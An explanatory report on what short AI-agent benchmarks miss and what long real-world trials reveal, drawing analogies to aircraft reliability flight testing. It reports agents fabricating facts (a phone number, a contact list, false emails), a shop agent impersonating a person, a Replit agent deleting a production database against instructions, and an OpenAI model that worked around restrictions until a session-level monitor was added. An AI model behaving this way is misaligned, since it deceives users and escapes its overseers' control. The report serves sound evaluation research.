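Little has been published about the faults that function and reliability flying found on other types. Public accounts tend to give the hours flown and some praise. *Boeing 777-300ER completes extended operations flight testing* (2004), for example, describes 38 flights totalling 267 hours, with simulated malfunctions and eight tests on one engine, and credits the aircraft with "superior reliability". Those flights were extended-operations tests, which are a separate requirement from function and reliability testing.

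Flight testing of the Boeing 787 exposed a serious fault before function and reliability testing began in 2011. In November 2010, a fire on board forced a test aircraft to divert to Laredo, Texas, and the FAA and Boeing grounded the test fleet until they had found the cause, NYCAviation reported.

Manufacturers record malfunctions for the regulator, but those records seldom seem to become public, so the lack of published faults doesn't mean the testing finds nothing. The Eclipse figures came out only because FAA employees complained about the certification and Congress took an interest. Without similar figures for other aircraft, outsiders cannot work out how many faults a typical programme finds, or how that number compares with the number airlines discover later.

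## What do short benchmarks of AI agents leave unmeasured?

Most scores for AI agents come from a single attempt at each of a set of short tasks. They give little idea of whether an agent would succeed a second time, keep track of a long job, produce work that an expert would accept, or leave the computer in good order afterwards. Benchmark designers have begun to measure some of these things, but measuring the rest probably requires using the agent for longer.

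### How a benchmark produces its score

A typical example is τ-bench, which Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues describe in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). The agent acts as a customer-service clerk for an airline or a shop. For each airline task, the evaluator loads a prepared database of flights and bookings and gives the agent the company's policy. A simulated customer then asks for something, such as an earlier flight. The agent asks questions, looks up records and changes the booking. A program compares the final database with the correct version, and the agent passes only if they match. The evaluator restores the original database before the next task.

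Other benchmarks differ mainly in how they check the agent's work. For GAIA, whose questions require web browsing and work with files, a program compares the agent's short answer with the known one. For SWE-bench Verified, which uses real programming problems from open-source projects, a program runs tests on the agent's code.

Restoring the database gives every agent the same starting point, which makes their scores comparable. It also erases everything else the agent did.

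### Succeeding more than once

An agent that scores 90% on a benchmark of 100 tasks might solve the same 90 on every attempt and always fail the other ten, or it might have a 90% chance of solving each task. One run can't distinguish these cases, but a firm would much prefer the predictable agent, because people could do the ten tasks it always fails.

Repeated attempts distinguish the two agents. The measure pass^k is the chance that k independent attempts at a task all succeed, which equals p^k if each attempt succeeds with probability p. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task has a pass^8 of 0.9^8, or 0.43, so it is more likely than not to fail at least once in eight attempts at a task. For the predictable agent, pass^8 averages 0.90 across the 100 tasks.

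Real agents seem to fall between these extremes. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a 2024 result in which the model GPT-4o completed 61% of τ-bench's shop tasks on one attempt, but only 25% on all of eight attempts. If every task had had the same 61% chance of success, the second figure would have been about 2%. GPT-4o must have completed some tasks nearly every time and others only occasionally.

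Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency differently. They take the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of success, divide it by its maximum of 0.25, and subtract the result from 1, which gives (2p − 1)². This "outcome consistency" is 0.64 at p = 0.9 and zero at p = 0.5. An agent that always fails scores 1, as does one that always succeeds, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. It also needs many runs, because with only five attempts at each task, an agent with p = 0.5 would score 0.2 on average instead of zero.

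This was one of twelve measures in their study of 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model attempted each of 165 GAIA tasks and 26 τ-bench tasks five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and interfered with about one tool call in five, for example by making it time out. Other measures covered how well an agent's stated confidence predicted its success, and how often and how seriously it broke the rules.

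Accuracy rose steadily over the period, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled failed tool calls well, but several did worse when the researchers reworded a request. Recent models improved more clearly at estimating their overall success rate and following rules.

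The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Developers have since released stronger models, so the gap between accuracy and reliability may have changed. The researchers used only one scaffold for each benchmark, and they acknowledge that how they chose and combined their measures was partly subjective.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that high capability ensures reliability only when accuracy is near perfect, and that agents are still far from that on realistic tasks. Under the formula, an agent with 90% accuracy can have an average outcome consistency anywhere from 0.64 to 1, depending on how its failures are spread over the tasks. At 99% accuracy, the average must be at least 0.96. The case for relying on capability alone is therefore fairly strong for routine tasks that an agent almost always completes, and weak for the rest.

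### Keeping track of a long task

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, estimates the length of task that an agent can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimates as rising from four seconds in 2019 to more than 16 hours in 2026. But only five of the 228 tasks in METR's January 2026 suite were 16 hours or longer, so the suite could provide little evidence about how agents perform at that length. Even 16 hours is only two working days, and an agent may finish such a task much faster than a person.

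XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) shows how misleading scores on short tasks can be. The model Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a version of an earlier benchmark whose tasks typically take a person about two minutes. The new benchmark has 108 computer tasks with a median length of about 1.6 hours. In June 2026 the same model had the best result on it, but completed only 20.6% of the tasks. It earned 54.8% of the available partial credit, so it often completed a good part of a task. None of the models compared by task length completed any task longer than 163 minutes.

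One task is to file an expenses claim. The agent has to follow the employer's guidelines, find the right amounts among receipts and bank charges, and copy the employee's details from an earlier report. A new email can change the claim while the agent is working. The agent should also notice an inconsistency and ask the user about it. In one example, an agent read the rules, checked the bank charges and submitted the claim, but it could still have wrong fields or missing documents.

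Agents made similar mistakes on other tasks. They forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked, and submitted work without checking it. They devoted less than 7% of their activity to recovering from errors and repairing them.

Khanal and colleagues studied task length more systematically. They tested ten open-weight models, which developers publish for others to run, on 396 tasks in three fields. Each model attempted each task three times with each of two scaffolds, producing 23,392 completed runs. With the simpler scaffold, the average success rate fell from 76.3% on tasks of up to five minutes to 52.1% on tasks of two hours or more. The table shows the average share of each task that the models completed, giving more weight to the more important parts.

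| Field | Up to 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | 2 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Task length had a large effect on software tasks and almost none on document processing. A document task that takes a person 45 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, so human time is an imperfect measure of a task's length for an agent. Conversely, *OSWORLD 2.0* found that 44% of the tasks a person could finish in under half an hour were still hard for agents, partly because some required them to react quickly to a moving screen.

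Khanal and colleagues also argue that success falls faster with task length than it would if errors were independent. They treat a task of 30 to 120 minutes as having about four times as many steps as a short one. If errors were independent, a model that completes 75.8% of short tasks would complete 0.758^4, or 33%, of the longer ones. The model in their example completed only 22.2%. But of the ten models in the study, only two do worse than this calculation predicts, and several do much better. The study is good evidence that long tasks are harder, but it only weakly supports the general claim that success falls faster than independent errors would explain.

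### Work that passes the tests

An automatic grader checks only what its designer wrote into it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares this kind of grading with the judgement of project maintainers, who decide whether to merge a proposed change (a "pull request", or PR) into a project's code. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR found that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed SWE-bench's tests.

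Maintainers also reject some good code, and they may disagree with one another. To allow for this, METR included human-written changes known to be good in the review, according to LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human*. The estimate of one half already includes this adjustment. The reasons for rejection included poor code quality, damage to unrelated code and failures of the main function, according to daily.dev's summary of the study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*.

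If an agent scores 60% on the benchmark and maintainers would accept half of its passing changes, only about 30% of its first submissions are usable. The agent might do better with feedback. METR points out that the agents in its study had no chance to respond to comments, which human developers normally do. Those agents also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so newer ones may do better.

A program can confirm that a result meets the stated requirements, but the person who has to use it may care about many other things. Similarly, the Eclipse 500 jet met the minimum standards for a certificate in 2006 while its flaps were still failing.

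An agent can also reach a correct result by a bad method. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that changes the right booking without first checking the caller's identity. A grader that checks only the final database would pass this agent, because the booking is correct. The researchers therefore had another language model check the logs for broken rules. This catches more than the database check, although that model can also make mistakes.

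### Side effects and what builds up

*OSWORLD 2.0* includes checks for harmful side effects in some of its tasks. In one case, an agent uploaded a software project but included a file containing a secret access key. In another, an agent noticed that the computer had only about 398 megabytes of disk space left, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, and filled the disk. In a third, an agent responded to an unexpected prompt by repeatedly shutting down an office program and ignoring its warnings about recovering documents.

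On a real computer, a full disk might stop the next job, and a lost document might matter a week later. Benchmarks normally undo both by resetting the environment between attempts. Khanal and colleagues, for example, ran every attempt in a temporary workspace so that one could not affect another. That is sensible for comparing models, but it means that an agent never has to work with the consequences of mistakes it made in earlier attempts.

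Suppose that for every 100 claims, an expenses agent writes one false note in its memory file, such as the wrong spending limit for a department. In a benchmark of 200 separate claims, it would write about two false notes, and the reset after each claim would erase them before they could do any harm. At 20 claims a day, the same agent would write about 16 false notes in 80 working days. If nobody corrected them, it might consult some of them hundreds of times. Its work could get steadily worse even if it kept writing false notes at the same rate.

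There is little direct evidence on how serious a problem outdated notes are for agents. Khanal and colleagues tested a scaffold that let an agent keep notes during a task. On tasks longer than half an hour, the notes helped none of the ten models and made six of them worse, probably because writing and rereading the notes used up time and attention. But every task started with an empty notebook, so the experiment did not test what happens when old notes go out of date.

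Soon after Microsoft released a preview of its chatbot Bing Chat in 2023, users found that in long conversations it invented facts, became argumentative and declared emotional attachments. Rabanser and colleagues recount that Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations. Tests that used only short exchanges could easily have missed these faults. Users did much of the testing, as airlines had with new aircraft before 1947.

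### What benchmarks do well

Benchmarks remain valuable because they are often cheap and other people can repeat them. Khanal and colleagues estimate that their study cost $80 to $120, or about half a cent per run. At that price, a developer can test every new version of an agent on the same tasks and quickly see whether it has become worse. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) advocate a different method, in which evaluators study a few long tasks in real settings, but they accept that it can't rank agents cleanly. With so few runs, chance differences may be larger than differences between agents.

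The cost advantage of benchmarks shrinks as their tasks become more realistic. Claude Opus 4.8's best result on *OSWORLD 2.0* cost about $72 per task, or roughly $7,800 for all 108. Running each task five times to measure consistency would cost about $39,000.

Kapoor and colleagues also argue that benchmarks can both overstate and understate what agents can do. Benchmarks are likely to overstate it because developers can train on any task precise enough to grade automatically. Test questions, or close paraphrases of them, may also leak into the training data. And benchmark tasks leave out much of what makes real work messy, such as vague requests.

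When benchmarks understate what agents can do, the cause is often mundane. An agent may fail because a website requires it to prove that it is human or a service limits its requests, when a colleague could have solved the problem in seconds. Evaluators who run hundreds of tasks can't step in each time, and they usually limit the time and money an agent may spend. The answer key may also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. When they compared the two sets, agents were significantly more accurate on the 26 sound tasks.

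These errors don't reliably cancel out. An agent could score too high on programming problems that resemble its training and too low on web tasks that block automated visitors. Kapoor and colleagues are most interested in the best an agent can do under favourable conditions, because that gives early warning of what may soon become common. But a firm deciding whether to rely on an agent needs to know its usual performance, including how often it needs help.

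### Which gaps need long use

Better benchmarks could close several of these gaps. Designers can run each task several times to measure consistency, and reword instructions or inject faults to measure some kinds of robustness. They can have human experts review a sample of the results, and add checks for any side effects they foresee, such as a leaked key.

Short benchmarks can even test how well an agent waits. *SentinelBench* has 100 tasks in imitation web applications where scripted events occur over time. For instance, the agent might have to watch a jobs page and apply when a suitable post appears. In 20 of the tasks the event never happens, so an agent can't succeed on them by claiming that it has. The tasks last ten minutes by default, but evaluators can lengthen them. At 40 minutes, an agent using GPT-5.4 with a simple sleep timer cost about ten times as much as one that could wait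 for the page to change ($4.65 against $0.48). It also completed fewer tasks (56% against 69%).

These tests include only faults that their designers thought of. Rabanser and colleagues report that most models did nearly as well with injected faults as without them, but they warn that the faults covered only a small part of what agents meet in use. The tests did not include changes to the structure of a database, for example. Rabanser and colleagues also suggest that their measures could have given early warning of several well-known failures, including one in which an agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database against instructions. They made this assessment after the failures had happened, as the FAA did in its judgement on the Eclipse 500.

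Benchmarks also leave out some failures on purpose. In a preliminary run, Khanal and colleagues found that three models on free plans used up their daily allowance after the short tasks and before the long ones, which inflated their measured success by up to 15%. The researchers excluded the affected runs and used paid services for the main study. That was reasonable for comparing models, but for a firm that depends on the agent every afternoon, running out of allowance is also a failure.

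Short benchmarks also don't measure the operational profile, which is the mix of tasks and conditions a system meets in use and how often each occurs. Suppose an expenses agent handles 98% of domestic claims correctly but only 70% of foreign ones. It would score 84% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each, but would get 96.6% right in a firm where 5% of claims are foreign. The firm could easily correct the score if it knew its own mix, but it may not know how often receipts are illegible or managers change their minds. Rabanser and colleagues consider the profile of a general-purpose agent too open-ended to define at present, but for one agent in one job, a few weeks of ordinary work would give a reasonable first estimate of the profile.

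Accumulated state is the hardest thing to measure with separate short tasks. A designer could run several hundred tasks in sequence without resetting the computer, which would probably reveal full disks and some false notes. But the designer would still have to decide which records go out of date, which forms change and what users do when the agent makes a mistake. An agent might also behave differently if it recognised the sequence as a test. Long use is most useful for finding problems that depend on the agent's own history or that nobody has thought to test for.

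## What have long trials of agents in real settings shown?

In long trials, agents have shown that they can keep a project going for several days with little help. They have also forgotten instructions, invented facts and given up on good ideas too early. A short benchmark could have revealed many of these faults if its designer had thought to test for them. A few seem to have appeared only because the agent had been running for a long time, and those are the best argument for a service trial. Hardly any of the trials measured how reliable an agent is in ordinary work.

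Kapoor and colleagues call most trials of this kind open-world evaluations. They distinguish them from other evaluations on five dimensions:

- **Openness:** whether the agent deals with live users, services or platforms.
- **Complexity and duration:** whether the task would take a person days or weeks and has many steps that depend on one another.
- **Number of tasks:** whether there are few enough to inspect each one closely.
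- **Human intervention:** whether people may help when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test.
- **Method of evaluation:** whether the evaluators rely on reading logs closely or on an average score.

No single dimension determines whether a trial counts as an open-world evaluation. In 2025 Anthropic broadcast one of its models playing a Pokémon video game, and the model got stuck in one part of the game for about 80 hours. Kapoor and colleagues count this as an open-world evaluation, even though the game was a closed environment, because it was one long task that people followed in detail.

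### Finishing a project that lasts for days

In their first trial, Kapoor and colleagues gave an agent the task of publishing an iPhone app. Most coding benchmarks end when the code works, but to publish an app, a developer must also set up accounts and security certificates, write a privacy policy, answer Apple's questionnaires and wait for Apple to review the app. The agent ran Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold for long-running jobs, and had access to a Mac and the necessary accounts.

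In about 45 minutes, the agent wrote a simple breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, filled in the forms and submitted the app. Apple approved it ten days later.

People had to step in five times. Four of the interventions had causes outside the agent. The scaffold crashed once, and some steps, such as confirming a login and approving the release, required a person. The researchers acknowledge that not blaming the agent for the crash was a judgement call. The one avoidable intervention came when the agent could not find the account credentials the researchers had given it. A researcher suggested reusing them, and the agent then found a stored key that let it continue.

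The logs showed that the agent had entered a made-up phone number in Apple's form, which nobody had noticed during the run. It had no number to enter and, instead of asking for one, picked one from those reserved for fiction. The researchers had told the agent they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, and they suspect this encouraged it to invent the number. The finished app also had a sound switch that did nothing, and its App Store screenshot had formatting errors. Apple approved it anyway, so approval was a weak test of quality.

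The agent spent nearly all of the ten days waiting for a reply from Apple. The researchers had set the scaffold to wake it every five minutes to check for one. Partway through, without prompting, the agent began handing these checks to subagents (helper agents it starts for a particular job) and keeping shorter daily notes. Its running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3. The whole trial cost about $1,000, compared with about $8,400 for ten days at the higher rate.

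Short tests could have caught most of these faults. A tester could give an agent a form with a telephone field, leave the number out of the instructions, and check whether the agent asks for a number or invents one. Anyone who tried the switch would find that it did nothing. The loss of the credentials depended more on the length of the run, because the agent had received them earlier and later lost track of them. A benchmark of short tasks that gives the agent everything it needs at the start of each one would rarely expose this. But the trial involved less than an hour of building, so it is weak evidence about how well an agent sustains difficult work.

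Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents much harder work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They asked an agent to answer the central research question of each of two AI papers, which were unpublished so that the agents could not look up the answers. One question was how far people can control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data fed to a certain kind of model have changed in character. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

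Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw and had six days, including a one-day extension, with $3,000 to spend on model use and separate credit for rented processors. The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. When the researchers surveyed colleagues beforehand, nine of the eleven who answered a question about likely problems expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

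The original authors still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents had chosen data without good reason and drawn conclusions that the evidence did not support. They also found the writing very hard to follow.

One agent planned about 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small tests, and neither fundamentally changed direction afterwards. A subagent that reviewed their drafts never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

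The agents also stopped following instructions as the days went by. At first, for example, they acknowledged the rules about how long to explore, but later they ignored them. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which alone would have disqualified them.

These results warrant caution because they come from only two projects. The reviewers had also already answered the same questions in their own way, and they knew that agents had written the papers. A conflict between OpenClaw and the model forced the researchers to reset one agent's session 14 times and the other's five times. Each reset erased some of the agent's working context, so the scaffold may account for part of the forgetting.

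The two runs failed in similar ways despite the difference in resets. When the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, they saw nearly all of the same failures. That agent mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days. It did find a data set with real changes, whereas the earlier agents had relied almost entirely on artificial ones.

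An expert could have found the poor choice of data without a six-day trial, by asking an agent for a research plan and grading it the same afternoon. Finding that fault required a good judge, which an automatically graded benchmark lacks. The trial's length mattered more for revealing the forgotten instructions, because on a short task the model can usually keep all of them in view. It also mattered for revealing the failure to start again. Evaluators who stopped the test after ten hours would have seen the agents abandon their boldest ideas, a choice that might have been sensible. They would have missed that the agents never tried a fundamentally different approach in the more than 100 hours that remained.

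### Running a shop for months

Running a small shop is closer to what most businesses would want from an agent, because the tasks are simple and keep coming. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation firm, let an agent run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment.

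The agent, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices, ordered from a wholesaler and dealt with customers through the office messaging system. Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler and filled the shelves. The agent kept notes on things like its cash balance because the shop's full history would have been too long for the model to process at once.

The shop lost money. The agent turned down an easy profit when a customer offered $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 online. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. Customers talked it into discounts and free goods. After one employee questioned this, the agent announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

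The agent's strangest fault lasted from 31 March to 1 April 2025. It referred to a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, then claimed to be a person and promised to deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer. When staff objected, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal after giving a false explanation that involved an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode or how the agent recovered.

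Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report, published in December 2025, covers the next phase, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. They gave the agent software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser, and a constant view of what each item had cost. They also instructed it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them to customers. Anthropic considers this procedure one of the most effective changes, though it raised prices and lengthened waits.

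The companies also added two agents. One designed and sold branded clothing and other goods, with some success. The other acted as a manager and was supposed to impose discipline. After it was added, the number of discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same underlying model as the shop agent, so it shared many of the weaknesses it was meant to correct.

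The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from any one change, because the companies kept altering the models, tools and instructions. Anthropic's staff also grew tired of pressing for discounts, which would have helped profits even if the agent had stayed the same.

Other weaknesses remained. The shop agent and its manager were ready to agree on a fixed price for a later delivery of onions, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After a report of theft, the shop agent offered an employee a security job at less than California's minimum wage. It also accepted an unsupported claim about the result of a vote and announced that an employee was the new chief executive.

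The onion contract is quick to test once somebody has thought of it, but hard to think of in advance. Real customers were useful because they supplied situations that Anthropic had not planned for. Sales below cost and excessive discounts are easier to predict, and a benchmark with simulated customers, like τ-bench, could measure both.

Andon Labs had already built a simulated version of the business, called Vending-Bench, and the office shop was meant to test how well the simulation's results carried over to the real world. Anthropic does not list which of the shop's faults had appeared in the simulation, but it later concluded that simulations had limits.

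Other faults took time to appear. The agent decided to stop giving discounts but started again several days later, which a shorter trial would have missed. The manager and the shop agent sometimes exchanged messages all night, drifting from sales targets to "eternal transcendence". A test of a few minutes would have missed this too, although earlier testing had given some warning, since Anthropic had described similar behaviour in the documentation for its Claude 4 models. The April episode is harder to classify because nobody knows its cause. It happened once in about a month, so even a second month-long trial might not have reproduced it.

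Andon Labs has since given another Claude-based agent a three-year lease on a shop, according to Kapoor and colleagues. The agent's job is to run the shop at a profit, which includes hiring the staff.

### Memory and work that build up

The AI Village is a public experiment with AI agents that began in April 2025. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* covers the first nine months. The organisers gave each agent a computer, internet access and a place in a group chat, and set a new goal every one to four weeks, such as raising money for charity or building an audience for a newsletter. Each agent keeps its memory from one goal to the next.

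Nineteen models from five companies took part, and the agents worked on 16 goals, spending 20 to 80 hours on each. Daily sessions grew from two hours to four or five. An agent that took part every weekday would have run for roughly 600 hours, twice the longer minimum for function and reliability testing.

The Village provides a real example of a problem that short benchmarks with a fresh start cannot produce. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, spent most of two weeks failing to list a product in an online shop because it kept clicking in the wrong place. It recorded the failures in its memory as software faults, which led it to expect that the next misclick would be one too. It spent much of that time convinced that it was trapped, and published a plea for help. The expenses agent that keeps consulting a false note has much the same problem.

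Tekofsky cautions that only one copy of each model took part, with one accumulated memory, so the example doesn't show whether a fresh copy of Gemini would have developed the same habit.

False information also spread between agents. OpenAI's o3 referred to a nonexistent contact list of 93 people, the other agents accepted the claim, and the group lost more than eight hours. After months of similar fabrications, the organisers removed o3. They also told the agents not to send unsolicited messages, after Claude agents had tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained false claims. A short test can catch an invented list, but only a trial with several agents running for hours can show how much trouble it causes.

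Newer models did better. In one project, Claude Opus 4.5 produced 18 exhibits for an online museum, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced eight. Late-2025 agents were generally more truthful and stayed on task for longer, though they often became less effective after finishing the most obvious work. A benchmark that ends at that point would not measure this decline.

Results from a real setting can also change for reasons unrelated to the agent. In April 2026 AI Digest, which runs the Village, repeated the charity goal it had used to start the experiment a year earlier. It limited the number of agents to make the two attempts easier to compare. The newer agents raised $510, against about $2,000 the first time. Tekofsky's *More capable AI, less money raised* attributes the drop mainly to a smaller audience, since the audience had provided most of the earlier donations. People could no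 longer join the agents' chat, and an AI fundraiser was less of a novelty. The money alone would suggest that the agents had become worse, but Tekofsky considers the newer ones much more capable.

Work can accumulate in a product as well as in an agent's memory. In an experiment that Kapoor and colleagues describe, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into code a computer can run. After two weeks, the compiler could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system, and passed 99% of a standard set of tests. But when the code reached about 100,000 lines, the agents' fixes began to break parts that had worked.

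SWE-bench would be unlikely to reveal this limit, because its tasks start from projects that people have written and maintained. A benchmark could start from a saved copy of the agents' own 100,000 lines of code, but someone would first have to run the agents long enough to produce it.

### Behaviour that earlier tests missed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Staff used it on a limited scale while the company monitored it. OpenAI observed unwanted behaviour that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed, and suspended access to the model.

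The incidents had a common pattern. When earlier models met a restriction, they usually stopped and returned to the user. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes found a way around the restriction. In some cases, each step looked acceptable on its own, but the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI's controls, like those of many AI assistants, checked actions one at a time. Its evaluations presumably had the same weakness, since evaluators had little reason to test what happens after an hour of trying when models gave up quickly.

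In one incident, the model took about an hour to get past the restriction while working on a public benchmark. With a ten-minute limit, evaluators would probably have missed it. They can therefore find this kind of behaviour with a benchmark if they give the agent enough time and examine its actions as well as its score.

OpenAI used the incidents to write new evaluations. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained the model to remember them better. Kirgis and colleagues saw a similar problem in another company's model, so the weakness is probably not limited to one product. OpenAI also added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a session and can pause it for the user to inspect.

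OpenAI tested these safeguards by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than the old controls had, and OpenAI judged all the ones it missed to be low in severity. The company then restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in several weeks of use.

This case is stronger evidence for a service trial than the others, because the model's users were doing their own work and the company had already applied its usual tests. But it is one developer's account of its own product. OpenAI does not say how many hours the model ran or how many incidents occurred, so outsiders cannot calculate the failure rate or how much it fell.

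Long use and short tests can also support each other. Once people had seen a failure in use, OpenAI could turn it into one of the new evaluations and run that evaluation on later versions. It found that better results on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in use. A service trial might therefore need to find each kind of fault only once.

### How these trials differ from function and reliability testing

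Open-world evaluations mostly test for the best an agent can do, whereas function and reliability testing examines typical use. Kapoor and colleagues accept that one success under favourable conditions shows that something is possible but may be poor evidence of how a typical attempt would go. With only one attempt each, an agent that can publish an app nine times in ten and one that can do so one time in three might both succeed.

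They plan to run a new experiment every one to two months, according to Princeton University. If each experiment sets a different task, the results will show the range of what agents can do but won't provide a record of one agent doing the same job over time.

The people running these trials also made changes during them. The table leaves out OpenAI's internal use, for which there are few details.

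| Trial | Length | Runs | What people changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone app | Ten days | One | Restarted the scaffold; helped with credentials |
| Research papers | Six days each | Two, plus a repeat of one with another model | Repaired the scaffold; extended the deadline; asked for clearer writing |
| Project Vend | About a month, then several more | One continuing business | Models, tools, instructions and number of agents |
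| AI Village | Nine months in 2025 | One copy of each model | Goals, models, daily hours and instructions |

Such changes make sense when the purpose is to learn what an agent could do with better support, but they make it hard to tell which version the results describe. By the standard regulators apply to a test aircraft, Project Vend was mostly development work.

The users were not always typical, either. Anthropic's employees tried to make the shop agent misbehave as soon as they could talk to it, and the company later invited *Wall Street Journal* journalists to do the same. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the operational profile of an ordinary office shop surely includes fewer requests of this kind, such as those for gold bars below market price. The number of failures in the trial is therefore a poor guide to the number an ordinary shop would have.

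A long time limit does not guarantee a long trial. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, one agent declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after the automated reviewer had rejected it again. Test crews accumulate 150 hours because they are scheduled to keep flying, whereas an agent with a single project can decide that it has finished. The shop agent could not do this while customers kept writing to it, so the shop is a better model for a service trial than a research project is.

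An agent's software can record every action automatically, but a long run may produce hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), and Kapoor and colleagues warn that any reading of such logs may miss something important. They also found that nearly all published open-world evaluations lacked at least one basic element, such as a clear statement of what the trial measured or a record of when people helped the agent.

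Outside observers are also rare. Kapoor and colleagues note that the only account of a trial often comes from the people who ran it, with nothing like the FAA inspector's separate record.

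## How would a service trial for an AI agent be designed?

In a service trial, one fixed version of an agent would do a specified kind of work for several weeks, alongside the people who will use it, while observers record what goes wrong. Most parts of an aircraft flight-test programme have a workable counterpart in such a trial. The two main weaknesses in the comparison are that developers change agents far more often than manufacturers change aircraft, and that a model may detect that it is on trial.

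No regulator or developer seems to have published a scheme that applies each element of function and reliability testing to AI agents, so the mapping below is an original proposal. The closest published idea is from Rabanser and colleagues, who suggest that an organisation could set minimum levels of consistency and safety for an agent to reach before it moves from a sandboxed pilot, sealed off from live systems, into normal use. They compare this with the certification of aviation systems. They don't say how long the pilot should last or who should take part, and they warn that developers could tune an agent to score well on the measures without fixing its faults.

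### An invoice agent in five firms

Suppose a developer has built an agent that handles supplier invoices. It reads each invoice, compares it with the purchase order and the delivery record, enters it in the accounts and prepares the payment. It also keeps a memory file of facts, such as which suppliers combine several orders in one invoice.

Five firms agree to use the agent for four 40-hour weeks each, which is 160 hours per firm and 800 agent-hours in total. Each firm's copy keeps its memory throughout the four weeks. The firm's accounts staff approve every payment before any money moves.

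| Element | Aircraft programme | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Operational profile | The variety of uses likely in routine service | Each firm's real invoices, as they arrive |
| Configuration | A nearly final aircraft, with every difference justified | A fixed model, scaffold, set of instructions and set of tools |
| Continuous schedule | A main aircraft flown as though in service | One copy per firm, working 40 hours a week with its memory kept |
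| Operators' staff | An operator's own pilots and mechanics where possible | The firms' own accounts staff, following the developer's manual |
| Abnormal conditions | Selected faults, simulated during the programme | Outages, poor scans and false requests to change bank details |
| Anomaly log | Every malfunction or unexpected behaviour | Every fault, correction and request for help |
| Stopping rule | A halt if flying becomes too hazardous or the data meaningless | A halt at all five firms after a serious fault |
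| Final report | An analysis of whether the design or manuals need to change | The same analysis, checked by an independent examiner |

The agent should already have done well on ordinary benchmarks, because a four-week trial in five firms is an expensive way to find basic failures, such as being unable to read a table. It should also go through a dry run. Kapoor and colleagues carried out two before their iPhone app trial, without submitting anything to Apple, and found several defects in the set-up that might have spoiled the main run. For the invoice agent, the developer could use last month's invoices with payments switched off.

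### Choosing the work

The operational profile comes from software reliability engineering, a field that John Musa helped create. In *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, Musa defines the profile as the complete set of a system's operations with the probability of each. An operation is a major task that the system completes before it returns control.

Musa's example is a telephone service that forwards calls. Testers assigned 85 of their 500 test cases to the processing of fax calls, matching its 17% share in the profile. In Musa's method, testers first run the new cases separately. They then run cases together, at random times and in roughly the proportions of the profile, so that the operations can interfere with one another as they would in use. Most benchmarks of AI agents only run cases separately.

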